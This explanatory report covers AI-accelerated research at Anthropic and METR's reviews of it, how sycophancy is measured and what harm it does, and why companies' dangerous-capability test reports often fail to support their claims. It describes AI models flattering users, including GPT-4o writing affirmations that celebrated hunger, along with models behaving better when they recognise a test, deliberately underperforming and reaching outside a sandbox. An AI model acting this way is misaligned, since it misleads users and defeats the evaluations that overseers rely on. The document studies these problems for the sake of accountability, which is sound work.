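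Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 26 days' worth of that work instantly. The project takes 74 days, so it goes 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to save 50 days.

| Share of the original time that AI removes | Overall speed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

As AI systems cut the time that research takes, the speed of research rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Removing half of the original time doubles the speed, and removing another quarter doubles it again. A society that waits for a dramatic acceleration before reacting may have little time left, which is a good reason to set the warning threshold low.

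By the same arithmetic, the staff polls can be accurate even if the company's gain is much smaller. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, a 100-day project would take about 50 days. Employees would correctly report a 12-fold speedup on that part of their work, while the company would only roughly double its speed.

However, the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much time it saves. Suppose Anthropic's staff used to do 100 pieces of research and still do them all, while Claude now leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude leads 35 of the 135 pieces, or 26%, but has saved the staff no time. This is plausible, since one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement. The extra experiments may still speed up progress, but only if some of them produce useful results.

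The 26% figure could also understate the effect, because Claude helps with much of the work that people lead. A developer that publishes such a share should state how it weights large and small tasks, how long the tasks would have taken people, and how many of them are new. Without these details, readers can't tell whether research has barely sped up or doubled in speed.

### METR checks Anthropic's reasoning

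Anthropic concluded in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. Its tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

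The survey had too few people and too few answer options, and METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters because with 16 people, each answer is worth about six percentage points. METR's more fundamental criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. As the table shows, AI would only have to halve the time research takes to double its speed.

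If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This kind of evidence exists only for models that the public can use, so outsiders can't supply what is missing when a developer makes a weak case about an unreleased model.

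By August the main question was how much AI had already sped up research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for this. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

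In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said it had not reached that doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

On 5 November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

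METR's suggestion is right, and developers should publish the estimate and its range beside any verdict about a threshold. An estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is almost the same finding as an estimate of 2.03, yet Anthropic's wording presented it as below a threshold. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its levels for both automating and accelerating research as "not reached". That verdict would be equally true whether a company's research had sped up by a tenth or nearly doubled in speed.

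In its May review, METR thought that Anthropic had too little evidence. By the November review, METR had seen a great deal of evidence inside the company, and the dispute was over whether Anthropic's public summary conveyed it.

### Twice as fast, with wide error bars

METR based the November review on eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

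Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not uncertainty from other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

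METR gave two possible explanations for that lower figure. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, comparing later progress with that period exaggerates the acceleration. Anthropic's own threshold requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate.

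METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It also guessed that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In the same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

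The argument depends mostly on that "if". METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer or a marking scheme can grade. Choosing which experiment to run next is harder to grade, and AI may be improving more slowly at it. The study is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up and weaker evidence that it has exactly doubled, and it can't show how long the acceleration will last.

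### Models that nobody outside has seen

Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff "heavily used" Model 2, the stronger of the two, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

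The August report was useful but already old when it came out. As thezvi points out, it described the situation on 15 July, a month earlier. METR's review of it followed on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had by then finished training two more models, Model 3 and Model 4. If progress was twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought as much change as 32 weeks used to.

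A model can be dangerous even if its developer never sells it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that thieves could steal such a model, employees could misuse it, and the model itself could pursue aims that nobody gave it. METR compares this with research on dangerous germs, where society expects strict security long before there is a product. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and forecast what their next models will be able to do. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, strengthened this argument.

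Maheshwari and colleagues' guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offers developers one format for reports on internal use that would satisfy the rules of California, New York and the European Union. A developer would write a report whenever its staff start using a substantially more capable or riskier model, and argue that this use is safe. To keep the work manageable, the report could usually cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model. Information about threats posed by the company's own staff would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

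Reports triggered by new models are better than reports on a fixed schedule when developers build new models every month or two. The public version should give the date when most employees got access to the model, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment. Outsiders can use that date to place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the released ones. Developers should also disclose how the model compares with the best one on sale, what work staff give it, what it can do without approval and how they monitor it. They can publish all of this without helping a rival build the model.

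### What the public needs to know

In October 2026 METR proposed a three-part way for developers to produce and share evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. The first part analyses a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour. The second assesses whether the AI agents a developer uses internally could do serious harm without getting caught. The third examines how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth at the developer.

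METR applied this third part in its November assessment of Anthropic. It tried to determine how fast capabilities were improving compared with the past, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether bottlenecks were likely to slow it down. These are the right questions for a government to ask, because each answer could change what it does. An acceleration caused by a burst of hiring would probably fade, while one caused by AI could continue as better AI sped up research further. If a shortage of computing power were about to stop progress, governments would have more time to write careful laws.

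Chan and colleagues also propose measuring whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace. This matters because the acceleration would be less worrying if safety research and oversight also doubled in speed. Readers can't tell from METR's headline figure of about two whether they did.

METR's proposal depends on developers inviting METR in. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models, and it lets them remove non-public information from what METR publishes. In 2025, METR's *AI action plan comment* recommended that the US government itself measure how far the leading developers have automated their research. A government that could legally demand the data wouldn't have to negotiate for it, but it would need staff who understand it.

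### Trade secrets and the risk of a race

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, but it wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

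The concern that publication could give rivals a roadmap is serious. If Anthropic has found a training method that makes research much faster, publishing it could speed up every rival, including careless ones. Voters don't need the details of the method, just as they don't need instructions for building a weapon. But withholding those details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons.

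Withholding evidence also does more harm here than it would for a well-understood test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the science of these risks is too young for anyone to develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. A bridge inspector can issue a certificate without publishing every measurement because other engineers agree on how to inspect a bridge. Nobody yet agrees on how to measure research acceleration, and METR's own team was divided, so other researchers would need the data to find the team's mistakes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of a runaway acceleration who complained that the report "is missing too much". More evidence would help both people who fear an acceleration and people who doubt it.

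Publishing even the headline figure might spur competitors to cut corners, as Shevlane and colleagues feared. But OpenAI had already announced its research intern and its plan for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it hardly needed METR's report to learn that AI can speed up research. The public had no comparable source, and warning it matters more than the small extra push the figure gives a rival.

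Developers should therefore publish how fast they are progressing but keep their methods secret. They can release the estimate, its range, the baseline and the index scores of unreleased models without describing any training method. After a year, they could also publish much of the redacted data, which would help rivals less by then but would still show whether the earlier estimates were right.

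A government shouldn't have to wait that long. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts heavy redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Officials could then check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

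## What should developers publish about sycophancy?

Developers have less excuse for secrecy about sycophancy than about weapons or the speed of their research. Knowing that a chatbot praises bad business plans doesn't help anyone carry out an attack or train a better model. But sycophancy may seem out of place among these dangers, because no single flattering answer is a catastrophe.

### Small harms to very many people

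One reason to report on sycophancy is that a model that flatters its users can harm far more people than a human adviser who flatters clients. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a change to the model led one in 10,000 of them to make a seriously bad decision, that would be 50,000 people.

Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. Flattery also makes the model harder to judge. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants frequently described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Grossman's buyer could open the box and count the apples, but a flattered user has to assess the advice after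 it has inflated their confidence.

The opposing view is that sycophancy is an ordinary product flaw, which companies will fix because users who dislike flattery will complain or leave. Friends flatter each other too, and some of what researchers call sycophancy may be kindness. Simanaitis (2026) quotes Meng, a critic of Cheng's work, who warns that reducing sycophancy could also make models seem less empathetic to users.

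A company that relies only on customer feedback would find flattery so crude that users laugh at it, but not the kind they enjoy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled versions of a chatbot, which agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The version that agreed was the one 54.6% wanted to continue with. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million real conversations. In rare cases Claude undermined users' ability to decide for themselves, and those users at first rated the conversations positively.

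### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

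In a short account published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

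| Check before launch | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Prepared tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The company launched the model because its numbers were good, despite testers' unease. The user trial was an especially poor guide to sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which a model can win through flattery.

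By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither of its accounts gives a rate of sycophancy for the old version or the new one, so readers can't tell how much sycophancy changed.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems as reason to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

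OpenAI kept its promise about testing. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model on prepared conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI did less well at keeping its promise to explain updates. It changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its handling of distressed users, but people used the new version for more than three weeks before OpenAI published the test results in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October. Outsiders can't judge the promise to block launches unless they know which test results would block one.

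### Four ways to measure it

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several different behaviours, and a model can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding another.

The simplest test checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly. A tester responds to each answer by saying it seems wrong, and the model changes 30 of them, or 15%. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the objections, because a model's answers vary between attempts. So the tester also repeats the questions without objecting, and the model changes 8 answers, or 4%. The objections therefore account for 11 percentage points. A developer that published only the 15% would overstate their effect by more than a third.

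With 200 questions, sampling error means the true effect could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 points. The test also covers only one objection. If each objection overturned 11% of the remaining answers, five objections would overturn about 44%. A developer could also get a perfect score by building a model that never admits a mistake, so the tester should also object to wrong answers and count how many the model corrects.

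A tester can check for undeserved praise by submitting the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the marks. Ideally, the two marks would be the same.

Endorsement of bad conduct is harder to score because there is no answer key. Cheng and colleagues used people's judgments instead, comparing how often human advisers and 11 models approved of users' actions or plans in everyday requests for advice. Human advisers approved in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. According to The Decoder, the gap ranged from 38 points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most. In one case, a person had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

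Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Forum members may be harsher than a friend or a counsellor. In their reply to Meng, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. That casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old now.

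Reinforcing a delusion, the most serious harm, may take hours of conversation. A tester can simulate a user who grows more convinced that aircraft are following him, and grade every reply. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes tests that simulate extended conversations of this kind. Single-question tests would miss the problem if each reply were only slightly too agreeable.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

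Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that either approved or disapproved of the person's conduct in a dispute. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | People | Effect on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to repair |
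|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | Up 2.07 points (62%) | Down 1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | Up 1.55 points (43%) | Down 1.04 points (21%) |
| Real dispute from the person's life, in a live chat | 800 | Up 1.03 points (25%) | Down 0.49 points (10%) |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but it still appeared after a single conversation. Neither a machine-like tone nor knowing that the advice came from an AI protected people from it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving advice.

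These figures compare approval with disapproval, so they don't isolate the effect of flattery. Part of the gap may come from people who became more apologetic because the AI had criticised them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used a neutral AI for comparison and found much smaller effects. In their main study, they assigned 1,364 people to one of three kinds of AI or to none, and those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They spent no less time with others. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict any more than the neutral AI did.

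This is only a partial replication, since it measured different outcomes, and Cheng and Lee co-wrote it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) provides more independent evidence. In its experiment, people tested their guesses about a hidden rule with help from a GPT model that had no instruction to flatter. Their confidence in their guesses rose by 5.4 points on average, again a small effect.

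The evidence suggests that sycophancy has a modest effect on ordinary users, which matters mainly because there are so many of them. It shows little about the rare people who come to serious harm, because an experiment that exposed them to that harm would be unethical.

### Why the companies' figures don't compare

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real use. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found 37,657 in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier then checked, among other things, whether Claude would push back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

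Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The comparison comes from a stress test in which the models had to continue real conversations where earlier Claude models had already been sycophantic. If many of those conversations came from Opus 4.6, the test favoured Opus 4.7, because it oversampled Opus 4.6's failures.

xAI has published a rate for a different behaviour, giving in when a user suggests a wrong answer. Its model cards put this at 7% for Grok 4 and at 19% to 23% for Grok 4.1, which followed in November 2025. Google claimed the same month that Gemini 3 showed reduced sycophancy, but its announcement gave no rate.

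OpenAI's 0.052, Anthropic's 9% and xAI's 7% can't be compared directly, although they look similar. OpenAI's figure is an average score on prepared conversations, Anthropic's is a share of real conversations about personal matters, and xAI's is a share of factual questions. Each figure can show whether that company's models are improving, as long as its test stays the same. xAI deserves some credit for publishing a number that got worse.

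### What a useful report would contain

Developers should run at least one shared public test, so that readers can compare companies, and a second private one, so that nobody can train a model to pass it. For each test, they should publish sample questions, the control condition and how often the model corrects real mistakes. They should also report how often human graders agree with the automatic grader, since it may score flattery too leniently.

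Developers should report how the model behaves after, say, 5, 20 and 50 exchanges, with its memory of earlier chats switched on and off. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. It has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over many messages, but that work is limited to self-harm and harm to others, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that slowly talks someone into leaving his job.

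Developers should publish every result with the model version and date, and repeat the tests after each update that affects personality. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. It did not announce the update that failed, because it expected the change to be subtle. Developers should also report whether they used users' ratings as a reward in training, and what result would have stopped the release.

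Finally, developers should publish how common the problem is in real use. OpenAI set a precedent in October 2025 with *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, for which more than 170 clinicians helped define and grade good answers.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Good answers on a hard test, old and new GPT-5 | Fall in bad answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
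| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% and 97% | About 80% |

With 500 million weekly users, 0.07% is 350,000 people and 0.15% is 750,000. The percentages count users in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so they don't measure sycophancy or the harm it causes. OpenAI reported how much the rate of bad answers fell but not the resulting rate. A 65% fall could leave one bad answer in ten or one in a thousand, and a health ministry would respond very differently to each.

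Developers should also publish the error rates of the classifiers they use to measure rare problems. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 700 in a million users have such signs, the classifier finds 630 of them but also flags 9,993 others, so only about 6% of the users it flags have such signs. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty and warned that its estimates might change materially. It also reported that its clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were good, which was as useful as publishing the scores.

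### What outsiders did with the evidence

Some people want companies to warn users, and bills in several US states would require labels on chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on 2,610 people who talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. A banner identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. A warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but they were still about as sure that they were right and no more willing to make amends. Publishing evidence about sycophancy will therefore help mostly by reaching people who can make a company change the model.

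State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in the United States, have tried to do that. On 10 December 2025, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) announced a joint letter demanding better safeguards. 9to5Mac's *Apple among companies warned by 42 Attorneys General* lists 13 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The attorneys general complained of "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reports that they threatened civil and criminal prosecution. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to respond, according to The Verge's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI*.

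The attorneys general relied on existing state law, not a statute about sycophancy. *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that they treated such outputs as possible "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users, and cited companies' duties to warn of risks and to avoid marketing defective products. In court, these theories would depend on what a company knew, so a prosecutor would want evidence like OpenAI's admission that it launched the April update despite its testers' unease. Other companies may be less frank as a result.

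The letter cited suicides and murders linked to chatbots as evidence of harm, according to Tech Digest's *U.S. state attorneys general warn AI companies to fix delusional outputs*. Such cases can show that serious harm has occurred, but not how often it happens or whether a newer model is safer. Only the companies have the conversations that could be used to answer those questions, and the attorneys general demanded that they let third parties audit their products.

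## How can outsiders tell whether a report is sound?

Few people outside an AI company can repeat its tests, which is why the attorneys general wanted auditors. But anyone can check whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion, and often it doesn't. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The models often seemed to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the companies mostly didn't explain why they thought these results showed that the models were safe.

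### How a result can mislead

A low score may show only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, up from 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had already got that predecessor to score 0.51 on the same problems. METR's score for the older model was therefore 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why.

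In a worse case, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't have shown that it wasn't. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. If an outsider got a much higher score than the developer did, that is a reason to be suspicious of the developer's report.

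The model in the report may also differ from the one people use. AISI's two results for Mythos Preview came from different versions, and SecureBio saw one Anthropic model's answers change within a month. Readers should therefore check the version and date of each result.

A test is saturated when the best models nearly always pass it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research were saturated. The company kept its conclusion about automated research but was noticeably less confident in it. When a test saturates, readers should look for the evidence that replaced it, which may be as weak as a staff survey.

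Without a human baseline, outsiders may not be able to tell how a developer reached its conclusion. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get people through the key stages of making a weapon, but it published no human scores. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if stronger. The difference matters because the model outscored experts on half the tests in the comparison by Reed and colleagues.

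Some developers don't tie their threshold to a score. OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. Deep Research, one of its products, had solved 70% of them. OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient, so readers can't tell whether a score of 90% would have changed its conclusion.

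Selective reporting is the hardest fault to spot, because the evidence is missing. The best method is to read the developer's previous report alongside the new one. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic left out that warning and said only that the models were below the threshold. It also wrote that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated networks than 3.7 Sonnet, which had already beaten two of them, but it gave no score.

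A developer can also publish a score with too little detail for anyone to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found this problem with most tests other than public benchmarks. Public benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's mix of tests was probably the most realistic of the three, but readers had to take more of its results on trust.

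Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, so the 3.1% rate at which Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox is hard to interpret. If it recognised half the scenarios as tests and stayed inside the sandbox in all of those, its rate in the other half would be 6.2%. If it recognised nine in ten, its rate in the rest would be 31%. Developers could publish a separate rate for scenarios where the model voiced suspicion, though a model may suspect a test without saying so.

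Redwood Research argues that tests of models' tendencies are less reliable than developers claim, partly because models probably know when someone is testing them. It adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. METR's own work also depends on such tests being reliable, though METR expresses more doubt about them than the companies do. Evidence from real use helps because a model has less reason to think that ordinary work is a test.

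### What a few attempts can prove

Many dangerous-capability tests involve so few attempts that luck can decide the result. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. A model with that rate has a 74% chance of failing each attempt, so it would fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians usually stop treating a result as plausible luck at that point, and they call the 26% figure a one-sided 95% upper bound.

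| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 30 attempts or more, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

A model can also fail ten out of ten attempts at a task and still be dangerous. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it will fail all ten attempts in about 60% of tests, but an attacker who can try 100 times unnoticed will almost certainly succeed at least once.

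A report can correctly say that a score did not reach a threshold even though the model's true success rate is above it. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts were compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If a developer had set its threshold at 50%, the score of 30% would fall below it, but the true rate might not. Ten straight failures would be convincing evidence that the model was below that threshold, because the highest plausible true rate would then be about 26%. With a threshold of 10%, the developer would need about 30 straight failures. Developers should say that a model is below a threshold only when the whole plausible range is below it, and otherwise call the result inconclusive.

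Anthropic's cyber results for Opus 4 show how few tests a reported result can rest on. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, the one easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of four. If the challenges are treated as a sample of similar ones, two out of four is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. If the models were equally good and two of their eight attempts succeeded, both successes would be Opus 4's by chance about one time in five.

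Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. It reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. Such a model would pass 65% of the time with ten attempts, but only 10% of the time with one. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic and OpenAI were nevertheless giving models only one attempt at these tasks.

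These calculations account only for chance, and they are valid only if each attempt is independent. Ten attempts at the same problem therefore reveal less about a model's general ability than one attempt at each of ten problems. Even 300 failures prove very little if the testers forgot to give the model a tool that any attacker would have.

### Making developers state their assumptions

None of the companies appears to have answered Stein-Perlman publicly. Anthropic had already conceded part of his point in October 2024, acknowledging that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, and said it had begun tracking the gaps.

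The companies could also reply that exact thresholds matter less if they add safeguards whenever they can't rule out danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without those safeguards. That decision required evidence that the model was below the threshold, and Stein-Perlman couldn't work out how Anthropic had concluded that it was. He also doubts that test results affect companies' decisions much. If he is right, a better explanation would matter mostly to governments and the public.

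*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend each one. For an existing model, it identifies three assumptions: that the developer has thought of every serious route to harm, that a model failing the test would also fail at the real task, and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. The second assumption does not hold if an attacker can avoid the step that the test measures. For example, a model that can't fix a failed laboratory procedure may still help someone find a procedure that rarely fails.

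Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger comes from human attackers, because experts can work out what attackers would try. They see no way yet to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no person has considered. Forecasting what future models can do requires seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

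Under their proposal, independent experts would review the list, and regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Most of the disagreement will be about the power to halt. The two researchers believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so a strict version of their rule would stop work on the most advanced models now. A government that thinks the danger is remote will not accept that, but it could still require the list without the halt. In either case, the list would leave out any assumptions that nobody realises they are making.

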